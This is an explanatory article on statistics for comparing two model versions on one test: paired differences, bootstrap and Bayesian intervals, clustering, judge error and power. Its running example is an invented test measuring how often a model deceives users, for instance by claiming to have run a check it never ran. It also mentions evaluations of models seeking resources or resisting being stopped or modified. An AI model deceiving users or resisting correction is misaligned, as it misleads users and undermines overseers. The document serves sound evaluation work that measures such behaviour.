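# Comparing two versions of a model on the same test: paired differences, bootstrap intervals and per-example analysis

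## What is compared when two model versions take the same test

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. Its developers often retrain it, fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller, specialised set of texts) or adjust how long it reasons before it answers. Any of these changes can also alter behaviour the developers didn't mean to change. To check for this, an evaluator gives the old and new versions the same prompts, scores every reply and compares the average scores. People rarely have time to score thousands of replies by hand, so a second language model, called the judge, usually scores them.

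Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, imagines a fine-tuned model whose rate of misaligned answers (roughly, answers that go against what its developers intended) rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. The rate more than doubles, but two runs of an unchanged model may also produce different rates, because the model's answers vary each time and the judge grading them makes mistakes. We can't interpret the rise without some idea of how much those two runs would differ.

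### The table behind the two rates

Take an invented test of 500 prompts, each of which gives a model some reason to deceive its user. Each version answers each prompt once. The judge reads all 1,000 replies and puts a flag on every reply it considers deceptive, such as one in which the model claims to have run a check that it never ran. The counts, also invented, are these:

| | New version flagged | New version not flagged | Total |
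|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version flagged** | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| **Old version not flagged** | 9 | 471 | 480 |
| **Total** | 15 | 485 | 500 |

An *example* is one prompt in the test set. Both versions answer every example, so the table sorts the 500 examples into four cells. The *base rate* is the share of replies that show the behaviour. Measured by the flags, it is 4.0% (20 of 500) for the old version and 3.0% (15 of 500) for the new one. The difference, always new minus old, is −1.0 percentage point, where a negative value means the new version has fewer flags.

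The same figure comes out of the individual examples. Score a flagged reply 1 and an unflagged reply 0, then subtract the old version's score from the new version's score on the same prompt. This is the *paired difference* for that example. It is +1 on the 9 prompts where only the new version drew a flag, −1 on the 14 where only the old version did, and 0 on the other 477. The average over all examples, which also goes by the name of paired difference, is

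$$\frac{9 \times (+1) + 14 \times (-1) + 477 \times 0}{500} = \frac{-5}{500} = -1.0 \text{ point.}$$

An example is *discordant* if the judge flags one version and not the other. *Equity in the Use of ChatGPT for the Classroom* (2024) compared ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4 on the same exam questions, and likewise calls a question discordant when only one version answered it correctly. The invented test has 23 discordant examples, which make up 4.6% of the test set. This share is called the *churn*.

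The difference comes from those 23 examples. If the judge had flagged both versions on 60 prompts instead of 6, with 54 fewer prompts in the "neither" cell, the rates would rise to 14.8% and 13.8%, but the difference would still be −1.0 point. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses McNemar's test, a method for paired yes-or-no outcomes, because pairs on which both measurements agree carry no information about a difference between them. Quinn McNemar introduced the test in 1947, according to *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018). Pairs that agree do affect the size of the difference in points, because they count towards the total. Another 500 prompts on which neither version was flagged would halve the difference to −0.5 points but leave the 9-to-14 split unchanged.

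The two rates alone don't determine the number of discordant examples. If all 15 of the new version's flags fell on prompts where the old version was also flagged, there would be 5 discordant examples, all improvements. If the two sets of flags did not overlap, there would be 35, with 20 improvements and 15 deteriorations. The first case looks like a small consistent gain and the second like a change in which prompts are flagged, but both give rates of 4.0% and 3.0% and a difference of −1.0 point, so readers can't tell them apart if an evaluator publishes only the averages.

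The strength of the evidence depends on how lopsided the discordant examples are. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a hypothetical case with 20 problems, in which a new method fixes 8 that the old one got wrong and breaks 1 that the old one got right. The gain is (8 − 1)/20, or 35 percentage points, and 8 of the 9 discordant examples favor the new method. In the deception test, the new version "fixes" 14 prompts and "breaks" 9, which is much closer to an even split.

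### Four questions about one difference

Whether the new version deceives less can mean several different questions, and the table is much more useful for answering some of them than others.

The narrowest question is how the two versions compare on these 500 prompts alone. For the replies already on file, the answer is 15 flags against 20. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, points out that unless the prompts stand for some larger population, the gap on exactly these items is a fixed quantity and needs no hypothesis test. That is true of the recorded replies, but each version answered only once and might answer differently on another run, so the count doesn't quite establish whether the new version *tends* to deceive less on these prompts. For a fixed set of questions, such as his example of a driving theory test whose questions are public, Wang (2025),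 in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends measuring only the variation between runs. The quantity to report is then the paired difference averaged over repeated runs, with an interval for that variation.

Most evaluators also want to know whether the rate would differ on new prompts of the same kind, because users will not type in those 500 prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a very large, unseen population of possible questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on all the questions that could have been in the set. NIST's summary of that work,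 *New Report*, notes that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because intervals for generalized accuracy must also allow for the choice of questions. Two evaluators could therefore give opposite answers from the same data and both be correct, if they were estimating different kinds of accuracy.

The paired difference, with a *bootstrap* interval, estimates how the two versions would differ on new prompts. The interval is calculated by redrawing the examples with replacement many times and recalculating the difference each time. Two other figures help when the interval includes zero. The *minimum detectable difference* is the smallest true difference that the test would detect 80% of the time at the 5% level. The *equivalence bound* is the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval of the difference, so it indicates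 how large a change the test could have missed.

A safety team may care more about particular prompts than about either average. If the new version has started to deceive users who ask about medication, it matters little that it deceives users less often on other prompts. The 23 discordant examples are the candidates for such changes, but one reply from each version is weak evidence about any single prompt. Comparing the number of discordant examples with the number between two runs of the old version helps show how much of the difference could be random variation. Repeated answers to one prompt can show whether behaviour on that prompt has changed.

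Finally, the change may be related to some property of the prompts, such as their topic, their length or the kind of pressure they put on the model. A *per-example correlation* between the paired difference and that property measures this relationship. Kaplan saw an example in a preliminary run over seven dimensions of alignment. The overall score did not change, but two of the dimensions (whether the model seeks resources for itself, and whether it accepts being stopped or modified) shifted more clearly than the rest. He had picked those two after seeing the results, so he wrote new questions for them and based his findings only on those questions. This precaution is sensible because anyone who searches enough properties will find one that seems to matter.

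### Where the uncertainty comes from

*Question noise* is the uncertainty that comes from which examples were drawn for the test. Wang gives a case with no other noise. One model gets 50 out of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and both would give the same answers if asked again. The second model is still not reliably better. If each question drawn has a 50% chance of being one the first model can answer, that model's score varies between sets of 100 questions with a standard deviation of 5, so a gap of 2 is not unusual.

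Counting prompts can overstate the evidence. Kaplan's test of self-interested behaviour has 180 prompts, but they are 30 questions in six wordings each, and a model that answers one wording badly is likely to answer the others badly too. The six wordings of a question form a *cluster*, a group of related examples. Kaplan therefore treats the 30 questions, not the 180 prompts, as the independent units.

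*Run-to-run noise* comes from the model. Miller splits the score on a question into the average the model would get if it answered the question over and over, and a random part specific to the answer it gave. For a yes-or-no flag, the average is the probability of a flag. If both versions deceive the user 30% of the time on a prompt, and each version replies once, the chance that exactly one reply is deceptive is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%. Discordant examples therefore occur even between identical models. In Wang's comparisons of pairs of models, run-to-run noise was typically larger than question noise. All his data come from tests of correct answers, though, and it is an open question whether the same holds for a behaviour as rare as deception in the invented test.

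*Judge error* can make the counts in the table wrong, because a flag is only the judge's opinion that a reply was deceptive. Some of the 20 flagged replies from the old version may be harmless, and some of the 471 examples in the "neither" cell may include deceptive replies that the judge missed. Occasional random errors add noise, much as a model's own variability does. Consistently misreading a certain style of reply is a worse problem if the new version uses that style more often, because adding prompts will not average the mistake away and the bootstrap interval does not account for it.

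### What a 95% interval means

If 1,000 evaluators each drew their own 500 prompts from the same population, ran both versions and calculated a 95% interval for the difference by a sound method, about 950 of the intervals would contain the true difference. The 95% is the long-run success rate for the whole sequence of intervals, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. Any one interval either contains the true difference or doesn't, and it is a mistake to say that there is a 95% chance that it does. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* traces this mistake to confusing what is known before the data arrive, when the method has a fixed chance of success, with what is known afterwards.

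Readers who find this confusing are not alone. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found persistent misreadings in every group, from students to statisticians and people who teach research methods.

Greenland and colleagues read the interval as the range of differences more compatible with the data than those outside it, provided the assumptions behind the calculation hold. For the deception test, these assumptions include that the prompts are a fair sample of the population of interest, that the calculation accounts for any clusters, and that nobody chose the analysis because of its result. Values outside the interval are not ruled out, and zero has no special status among the values inside it.

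The interval is also a poor forecast of a repeat test's result. Greenland and colleagues calculate that when two independent studies of equal precision measure the same quantity, the second estimate falls inside the first study's 95% interval only 83% of the time. The interval doesn't describe individual prompts either. With one reply from each version, the paired difference on a prompt can only be −1, 0 or +1, and an interval a few points wide around the average doesn't show which prompts had different results.

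For the 500 prompts here, the interval around the difference of −1.0 point will include zero. This can happen even on much larger tests when the two scores are close. Kotawala reports a gap of 0.46 points between the models gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on the 10,042 questions of the HellaSwag benchmark, and the bootstrap interval for that gap also includes zero.

The individual replies to the deception prompts give a different impression from the average. Of the 20 prompts flagged under the old version, 14 were not flagged under the new one, and 9 of the 15 flagged under the new version had passed under the old. The churn of 4.6% is higher than either version's flag rate. This is a *split result*, in which the average difference and the per-example analysis suggest different conclusions. The average gives no clear sign of a change, but most of the prompts flagged under each version were not flagged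 under the other. A second run of the old version would show how much of that turnover happens when the model has not changed.

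## Computing the paired difference and its bootstrap interval

An evaluator can compute the interval from the two sets of replies in a few lines of code. Most mistakes occur in deciding which rows belong together and what counts as one example.

### The procedure

The calculation starts from a table in which each row holds one prompt, the old version's score and the new version's score. The rows should be matched by an identifier, because matching by position in the file fails as soon as one run skips a prompt or finishes out of order. Misaligned rows are hard to notice because they leave both averages unchanged. If someone shuffled the new version's rows in the invented deception test, the rates would still be 4.0% and 3.0%, but flags would coincide only by chance, and the test would have about 34 discordant examples instead of 23. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a Python library for comparing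 model evaluations, builds every calculation on a table of this kind, with columns for the item's identifier, the model and the score.

If one version gave no reply to a prompt, that prompt has no paired difference. The evaluator can drop the prompt for both versions or score the missing reply by a rule fixed in advance. Dropping the prompt is risky if the failures are related to the behaviour being measured, for instance if the new version tends to time out on the prompts that press it hardest to deceive.

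Next, subtract the old score from the new score in each row and average the results. For the deception test this gives −1.0 point.

The bootstrap then imitates drawing a new test set. It draws 500 prompts from the 500 on file, with replacement, so that some prompts appear twice or more and about 37% do not appear at all. It averages the differences of the prompts drawn and repeats this many times:

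```
d = new score - old score, for each example
observed = mean(d)

repeat 10,000 times:
    rows = draw n example numbers from 1..n, with replacement
    store mean(d[rows])

interval = 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the stored means
```

One redraw might include 12 prompts on which only the new version was flagged and 11 on which only the old one was. Its difference would be (12 − 11)/500, or +0.2 points. The spread of the 10,000 stored differences estimates how much the result would vary between test sets of 500 prompts from the same population.

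Every redrawn difference is a multiple of 0.2 points, because one prompt more or less changes the average by 1/500. The lower end of the interval therefore comes out at −2.8 or −3.0, depending on the random draws, and the upper end usually at +0.8. More redraws make the ends steadier, because more of the stored differences lie beyond each end (about 250 with 10,000 redraws, but only about 25 with 1,000). Extra redraws add no information about the prompts, so they can't make up for a small test.

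Because the pseudocode redraws differences, both versions get the same prompts in each redraw. Some scores are not averages over examples, such as the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that get a flag). For these, the evaluator has to redraw the rows, recompute each version's score on the same rows and then subtract. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) follows this pattern for small language models trained in different ways, with ten training runs for each method. In each of 1,000 redraws, it scores every method on the same test examples, averages each method's score over its ten runs and subtracts one method's average from another's. It then takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these differences.

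### The formula, and how much the pairing helps

For a plain average, a formula gives nearly the same interval without any redrawing. The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that comes from chance alone. Miller estimates it from the spread of the paired differences. With $d_i$ for the difference on example $i$, $\bar d$ for their average and $n$ for the number of examples,

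$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}.$$

In the deception test the sum is 22.95. The 23 discordant examples contribute about 1 each, and the other 477 contribute about 0.05 in total. Dividing the sum by 500 × 499 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0096, or 0.96 points. The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −2.9 to +0.9 points.

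Miller also writes the formula in terms of the standard errors of the two separate scores and the correlation $r$ between them:

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_{\text{old}}^2 + SE_{\text{new}}^2 - 2\,r\,SE_{\text{old}}\,SE_{\text{new}}}.$$

The old version's rate has a standard error of 0.88 points and the new version's 0.76. The correlation across the 500 prompts is 0.32, because 6 prompts were flagged for both versions and fewer than 1 would be expected by chance. The formula again gives a standard error of 0.96 points for the difference. Dropping the last term treats the versions as if they had answered unrelated sets of prompts. The standard error is then 1.16 points, and the interval runs from −3.3 to +1.3.

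The same thing happens if an evaluator runs the bootstrap but redraws the prompts separately for each version. The code looks reasonable and the average is correct, but the separate draws remove the correlation, so the interval is as wide as the unpaired one. Without pairing, the evaluator would need about 735 prompts for each version, instead of 500, for a standard error of 0.96.

When the two standard errors are similar, pairing reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a share roughly equal to the correlation. Here the reduction is 32%. Miller miscalculates this reduction in his own example. For two models with equal variances of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5, he reports that pairing cuts the variance of the difference by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. His formula gives 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, which is a cut of one half.

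The two versions' results are correlated because some prompts tend to elicit deception from both versions and most elicit it from neither. The random variation in a single reply isn't shared between versions, so the correlation in a test with one reply per prompt is lower than the correlation between the versions' underlying tendencies. Miller asks evaluators to publish the correlation along with the difference, its standard error and its interval. Readers can't calculate the paired interval from the two rates and their standard errors alone.

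### Why overlapping intervals are a poor guide

Two models' separate intervals can overlap even when the interval for their paired difference excludes zero, so checking for overlap, as many readers do, can be misleading. In Miller's fictional example, Galleon scores 65.5% and Dreadnought 63.0% on 5,000 mathematics problems, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. Their separate 95% intervals, about 64.1 to 66.9 and 61.6 to 64.4, overlap. The correlation between the scores is 0.50, and the interval for the paired difference runs from +1.2 to +3.8 points.

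When each score has a standard error of 0.7, the two separate intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are more than 2.7 points apart. An unpaired interval for the difference excludes zero when the gap exceeds 1.9 points, and the paired interval, at this correlation, when it exceeds 1.4. Checking for overlap therefore misses real differences. But if the separate intervals don't overlap, the paired interval also excludes zero, at least when the intervals are built from standard errors. In the deception test, the separate intervals overlap and the paired interval includes zero, so the overlap check happens to give the right answer.

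### Paraphrases and repeated answers

The procedure so far assumes that the 500 prompts are independent draws. If they form clusters, the interval it gives is usually too narrow.

Miller's remedy, which he takes from the social sciences, is a clustered standard error. For the paired difference it is

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2},$$

where $c$ runs over the clusters. The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring. If the examples in a cluster all deviate in the same direction, the sums are large and so is the standard error. If they deviate independently they tend to cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

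The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller computed a clustered standard error of 1.34 points for an Anthropic model, against a naive one of 0.44. The variance is about nine times larger, so the score was about as precise as one from 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the clustered and naive errors were 1.62 and 0.86. On RACE-H, another reading test, they were 0.51 and 0.46. These are all standard errors of a single model's score. The correction for a difference between two versions may be smaller, because the effect of a passage that is hard for both largely cancels when the scores are subtracted.

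Suppose the 500 deception prompts consisted of 100 scenarios, each worded five ways. A standard rule from survey sampling is to multiply the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of examples per cluster and ρ is the correlation between differences within a cluster. With ρ at 0.5, the variance triples, the standard error rises from 0.96 to 1.66 points, and the interval widens to about −4.3 to +2.3.

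The bootstrap version of the correction redraws whole clusters. Each time it draws a scenario, it includes all five wordings, so if it draws the scenario twice, they all count twice. This method needs many clusters to work well. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each school mathematics question into a template with many variants. He kept the test at 100 problems, drew them from fewer and fewer templates, and counted how often each kind of 95% interval contained the score on the full pool.

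| 100 problems drawn as | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Ordinary interval contains the full-pool score | Cluster bootstrap interval does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide in every row, although the score became more than three times as variable. Redrawing templates restored most of the lost coverage with 20 templates but not with 10. In a second experiment, Qiu drew 40 programming tasks from only two code repositories, and intervals from redrawing repositories contained the full score 53% of the time. With a single repository they never contained it, because every redraw returns the same cluster. Qiu's solution is to estimate ρ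 from earlier results on similar questions and widen the ordinary interval accordingly, which brought coverage on the concentrated designs back to between 93% and 98%. Someone comparing two versions would need an estimate of ρ for the paired differences, which Qiu did not study.

Repeated answers to one prompt are also a cluster. An evaluator can handle them by averaging each version's answers to the prompt, subtracting the old version's average from the new version's, and treating the prompt as a single example. If the old version deceives the user in 3 of 10 replies to a prompt and the new version in 1 of 10, the paired difference for that prompt is −0.2. Entering all ten pairs of replies as separate rows would give the deception test 5,000 rows and make the standard error too small by a factor of up to √10, or about 3.2.

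Averaging repeated answers makes the result more precise, but only up to a limit. Miller works out a case in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance of the model's score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining variance is question noise, which can be reduced only by adding questions.

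### Percentile, BCa and studentised intervals

The *percentile* interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the redrawn differences. It works well when those differences are spread evenly around the observed one, but if they are lopsided, one end of the interval can be too close to the observed difference.

The *bias-corrected and accelerated* (BCa) interval uses the same redraws but takes its ends from different percentiles. The bias correction depends on how far the share of redrawn differences below the observed one is from half. The acceleration correction depends on the skew of the data, which the program usually measures by leaving out one example at a time. The 14-to-9 split in the deception test is only mildly skewed, so BCa uses roughly the 2.3rd and 97.3rd percentiles, and the ends move by at most one step of 0.2 points.

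A *studentised* interval corrects for the fact that the standard error is itself an estimate. In each redraw the program computes the standard error as well as the difference, and stores

$$t^* = \frac{\bar d^* - \bar d}{SE^*},$$

where the stars mark values from the redraw. It then replaces the ±1.96 of the formula with percentiles of the stored $t^*$ values. The lower end of the interval is the observed difference minus the 97.5th percentile times the observed standard error, and the upper end uses the 2.5th percentile in the same way. In theory this is more accurate for averages than the percentile method. It becomes erratic when behaviour is rare, because a redraw that happens to contain very few discordant examples has a standard error near zero and produces an enormous $t^*$.

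The percentile interval is a sensible default for a comparison like the deception test. An evaluator who computes all three intervals should decide beforehand which one to report. If the intervals differ by more than a step or two, the data are too few or too skewed to trust any of them without a second method.

### Tests that go with the interval

A significance test has a narrower purpose than the interval. It computes the p-value, which is how often a difference this large would appear if the versions did not differ at all.

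The *sign-flip permutation test* starts from the null hypothesis that the version labels are interchangeable, so a prompt with a paired difference of −1 could just as easily have had +1. The test flips the sign of each difference with probability one half, recomputes the average, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these averages at least as far from zero as the observed one. Flipping a zero changes nothing, so for the deception test this amounts to tossing a coin for each of the 23 discordant prompts and counting how often the split is at least as uneven as 14 to 9. If the prompts form clusters, all the differences in a cluster must flip together.

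McNemar's test makes the same comparison with a formula. Its exact form uses the binomial distribution, which describes the coin tosses, and gives the same p-value as going through every pattern of flips. Its approximate form uses a chi-squared distribution. Chandrahas's library switches to the exact form when there are fewer than 25 discordant pairs, so it would use that form for the deception test.

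His `compare` function returns a bootstrap interval for the paired difference alongside any of its paired tests. This is useful because a p-value doesn't indicate how large the difference might be. The interval and the test can disagree in close cases because the interval uses the variation around the observed difference, while the test uses the variation expected if there were no difference.

Chandrahas checked the routines against an established statistics package and, for small samples, against complete lists of sign patterns. His check on the bootstrap is weaker. He simulated 200 data sets and confirmed that about the expected number of 95% intervals contained the true value. With 200 trials, the measured coverage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a method with true coverage of 92.5% could easily pass.

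### Is the bootstrap needed, and is it enough?

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions. By the central limit theorem (CLT), the average of many independent scores is close to normally distributed, even when the individual scores are only zeros and ones. This justifies the 1.96 in the formula. He would keep the bootstrap for complicated sampling schemes and for scores that are not averages. The deception test results support his view, since the formula gives an interval of −2.9 to +0.9 and both ends of the bootstrap interval are within about a tenth of a point of those values.

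Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept the normal formula for tests with thousands of examples but reject it for tests with fewer than a few hundred. They simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, each with a known true success rate, and counted how often the intervals contained that rate. At 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal formula contained it 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests had lower coverage. If a model answers every question correctly, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as happened with real results on a 15-question mathematics competition.

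Bowyer and colleagues' objection applies to the bootstrap too. With 10,000 redraws and the percentile method, their bootstrap intervals also contained the true value too rarely. A redraw can only reuse examples already in the sample, so if a test of 50 prompts contains no discordant example, every redraw has a difference of exactly zero and both ends of the interval are zero. For an average, the bootstrap interval is also slightly narrower than the one from Miller's formula, by about 5% with ten examples and 0.1% with 500. Bowyer and colleagues did not test BCa or studentised intervals, which might do better on skewed data, but no kind of redrawing helps when all the differences are the same.

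For a single model's success rate, they recommend either the Wilson interval, an adjusted formula that never gives an interval of zero width, or a Bayesian interval. A Bayesian interval starts from a *prior*, which states how plausible different values are before seeing the data, and updates it with the results. For two models on the same questions, their method uses the four counts from a table like the one for the deception test. Its prior treats all success rates as equally likely and favours a positive correlation between the models. They provide the code. They also consider a simpler version reasonable, in which the evaluator estimates each rate separately and subtracts. On the deception test, the simpler version gives about −3.3 to +1.3, the same as the unpaired formula, so it loses the precision gained from pairing.

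It is less clear than the paper's title suggests how much of this applies to two versions of one model, which usually have similar true rates. In the main paired simulation, each model's true rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so most simulated pairs had very different rates. When Bowyer and colleagues gave both models the same rate, the paired normal interval performed about as well as the Bayesian one. The Bayesian interval's advantage appeared as the gap between the models' rates grew.

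However, exceeding a few hundred prompts does not necessarily make 500 enough. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately avoid naming a cut-off, and the evidence about a rare behaviour comes from the 23 discordant examples. Miller's formula is adequate for a first answer here, and a paired Bayesian interval, which takes a fraction of a second to compute, is a useful check on it. Below about 100 examples, the Bayesian interval is the better choice for the main result.

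### What redrawing the prompts leaves out

All of these intervals hold the judge and its instructions fixed. A different judge, or the same judge with a reworded instruction, might have flagged other replies. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the usual standard errors for safety ratings and political ideology were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that also allow for the choice of judge and wording. The fuller standard errors were therefore about 2.1 to 3.3 times the usual ones. An earlier version of the paper reported that the usual standard errors were 40% to 60% smaller.

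The safety application used 141 replies from four models to 36 prompts. Three judges rated the replies repeatedly under several wordings of the instructions. Messing divided the variance of the average score among its sources. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8%, and disagreement between judges about particular replies for another 16.7%. Variation between repeated calls to the same judge contributed less than 0.5%, so rerunning one judge ten times reveals almost nothing about the main source of error.

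More data can make an interval less likely to contain the true value. In a simulation based on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies, Messing took the average over three judges and five wordings as the true value. Nominal 95% intervals from one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage at 100 comparisons, but at 2,000 they contained the true value only 78% of the time because they had narrowed around that one judge's answer.

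These results don't mean that the interval for the deception test should be two or three times wider, because Messing studied the scores of single models, not paired differences between versions. Much of a judge's strictness cancels in the subtraction if the judge is equally strict with both versions, but not if it is stricter with the new version's style of reply. Messing notes that his method doesn't capture such interactions between model and judge. His fuller standard error is also meant for conclusions about judges in general. It is too large for an evaluator who cares only about a fixed panel of judges, and in his simulations of that case its intervals had 99% to 100% coverage.

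Some published intervals ignore even the choice of tasks and count only the variation between repeated runs. Messing lists several benchmarks that do this and quotes OpenAI's warning that its intervals of this type can be too narrow. On the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computer tasks, such intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, while Messing's intervals, which also allow for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the model, separate none.

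An evaluator can measure how much the choice of judge matters by having two other judges score the same 1,000 replies and computing the paired difference under each. In the safety application, Messing projected that using three judges with three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of one judge with one wording. Using five wordings and repeating every call eight times would raise the cost to 120 times that baseline and remove only another 5%.

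## What an interval that includes zero does and does not show

The 95% interval for the invented deception test, −2.9 to +0.9 points, leaves three possibilities: the two versions deceive users equally often, they differ by too little to matter, or 500 prompts are too few to tell. Researchers often conclude "no difference" without checking the other two. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant result.

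No interval can support the conclusion that the true difference is exactly zero, because zero is only one of the values inside it. In the deception test, a true difference of −2.0 is as far from the observed −1.0 as zero is. The data therefore fit a halving of the old version's rate, from 4% to 2%, about as well as they fit no change. More prompts would narrow the interval, but it would still contain values other than zero. *Making 'null effects' informative* allows one exception, when the entire population is tested and the difference is exactly zero. An evaluator can't do that here, because the population includes prompts that users have yet to write.

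To tell whether an interval includes zero because the difference is too small to matter or because there is too little data, an evaluator needs to know the smallest difference the test could detect and the smallest difference that would matter.

### The smallest difference the test could detect

A result is significant at the 5% level when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all repeat tests would not reach significance. For 80% of them to reach it, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger. The minimum detectable difference is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. With the standard error of 0.96 points from the previous section, this is 2.7 points.

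Halving the old rate would be a fall of 2 points, which is smaller than the minimum detectable difference. At the same standard error, the test would miss a fall of that size about 45% of the time. If the prompts were 100 scenarios in five wordings each, with the standard error of 1.66 points calculated earlier, the minimum detectable difference would be about 4.6 points, which is more than the old version's whole flag rate.

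Miller gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to detect a true difference $\delta$:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_{\text{old}}^2/K_{\text{old}}+\sigma_{\text{new}}^2/K_{\text{new}}\right)}{\delta^2}.$$

The two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, so the first bracket is about 7.85. $K$ is the number of times each version answers each prompt. The $\sigma^2$ terms measure how much a version's score varies between answers to the same prompt, and $\omega^2$ measures how much the true difference between the versions varies from prompt to prompt. When each version answers each prompt once, the second bracket is the variance of the paired differences, which is 0.046 in the deception test. Detecting a difference of 2 points then requires 7.85 × 0.046 / 0.02², or about 900 prompts. Detecting a difference of 1 point requires about 3,600, because halving the difference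 quadruples the number of prompts.

Both figures assume that churn stays at 4.6%. When the difference is small, the variance of the paired differences nearly equals the churn, so comparing versions that agree more often takes fewer prompts. Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* calculates that, for a 2-point gap in accuracy, a paired comparison needs 4,904 questions if the models agree on 75% of them, but 1,372 if they agree on 93%. If the models were tested on separate sets of questions and had accuracies of 80% and 82%, each would need 6,039.

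Miller also suggests that new tests should contain at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. That example reuses his miscalculated variance of 1/9, and the correct value of 1/12 gives about 730 questions.

Many safety tests are too small to detect changes that developers would care about. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) simulated eight published test suites on a model whose rate of unsafe replies falls from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of detecting this improvement ranged from 14.9% with 250 prompts to 59.3% with 2,100. A two-sided test would need about 4,670 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting it. These figures are for unpaired comparisons. In the best case, where every prompt flagged under the new model was also flagged under the old one, pairing could reduce the 4,670 to about 1,600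 by Miller's formula.

### Why power should not come from the observed difference

The chance of detecting a given true difference is the test's *power*. Some statistics programs report "observed power", which assumes that the true difference equals the observed one. For the deception test, observed power is about 18%. An evaluator might take this to mean that the test was too weak, or read a high figure after a non-significant result as evidence that there is no difference.

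Hoenig and Heisey (2001) argue in *The Abuse of Power* that observed power adds nothing to the p-value. Both depend only on the observed difference divided by its standard error, so one determines the other. A result with a p-value of 0.05 has an observed power of about 50%, and in an ordinary test of this kind a larger p-value always means lower observed power, so non-significant results don't have high observed power.

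Reasoning from observed power can get the strength of evidence backwards. Suppose a second test also finds a difference of −1.0 point, but with a standard error of 0.6 instead of 0.96. Its observed power is higher, about 39%, so someone using this method would call it stronger evidence for no difference. But it is actually stronger evidence of a difference, because the result is closer to significance.

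Even when the interval includes zero, the true difference can be as large as the minimum detectable difference, which depends on the precision of the test and not on the difference observed. The deception test would usually have detected a fall of 2.7 points, but its 95% interval extends to −2.9, so it doesn't exclude a fall of that size. Hoenig and Heisey construct a case in which the interval includes a value that the test had a 97% chance of detecting.

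Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) objects that calculating power after collecting the data doesn't automatically make the calculation invalid. This seems right for a difference chosen on other grounds, such as a halving of the old rate. The 55% figure above describes how sensitive the test was and helps with planning the next one. But Hoenig and Heisey are right that the interval already shows which differences the data support.

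*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of how stored memories drift when they pass between language models, tested one change to its method on 172 paired items. The change shifted the drift score by 0.009, with an interval of −0.014 to 0.033. The minimum detectable difference was about 0.033. The study concludes that the result is at least as consistent with an effect too small to detect as with no effect, and that only a much larger sample could distinguish the two. It estimates that this would take 10 to 15 times as many items, but that figure is less certain because it treats the observed 0.009 as the true effect.

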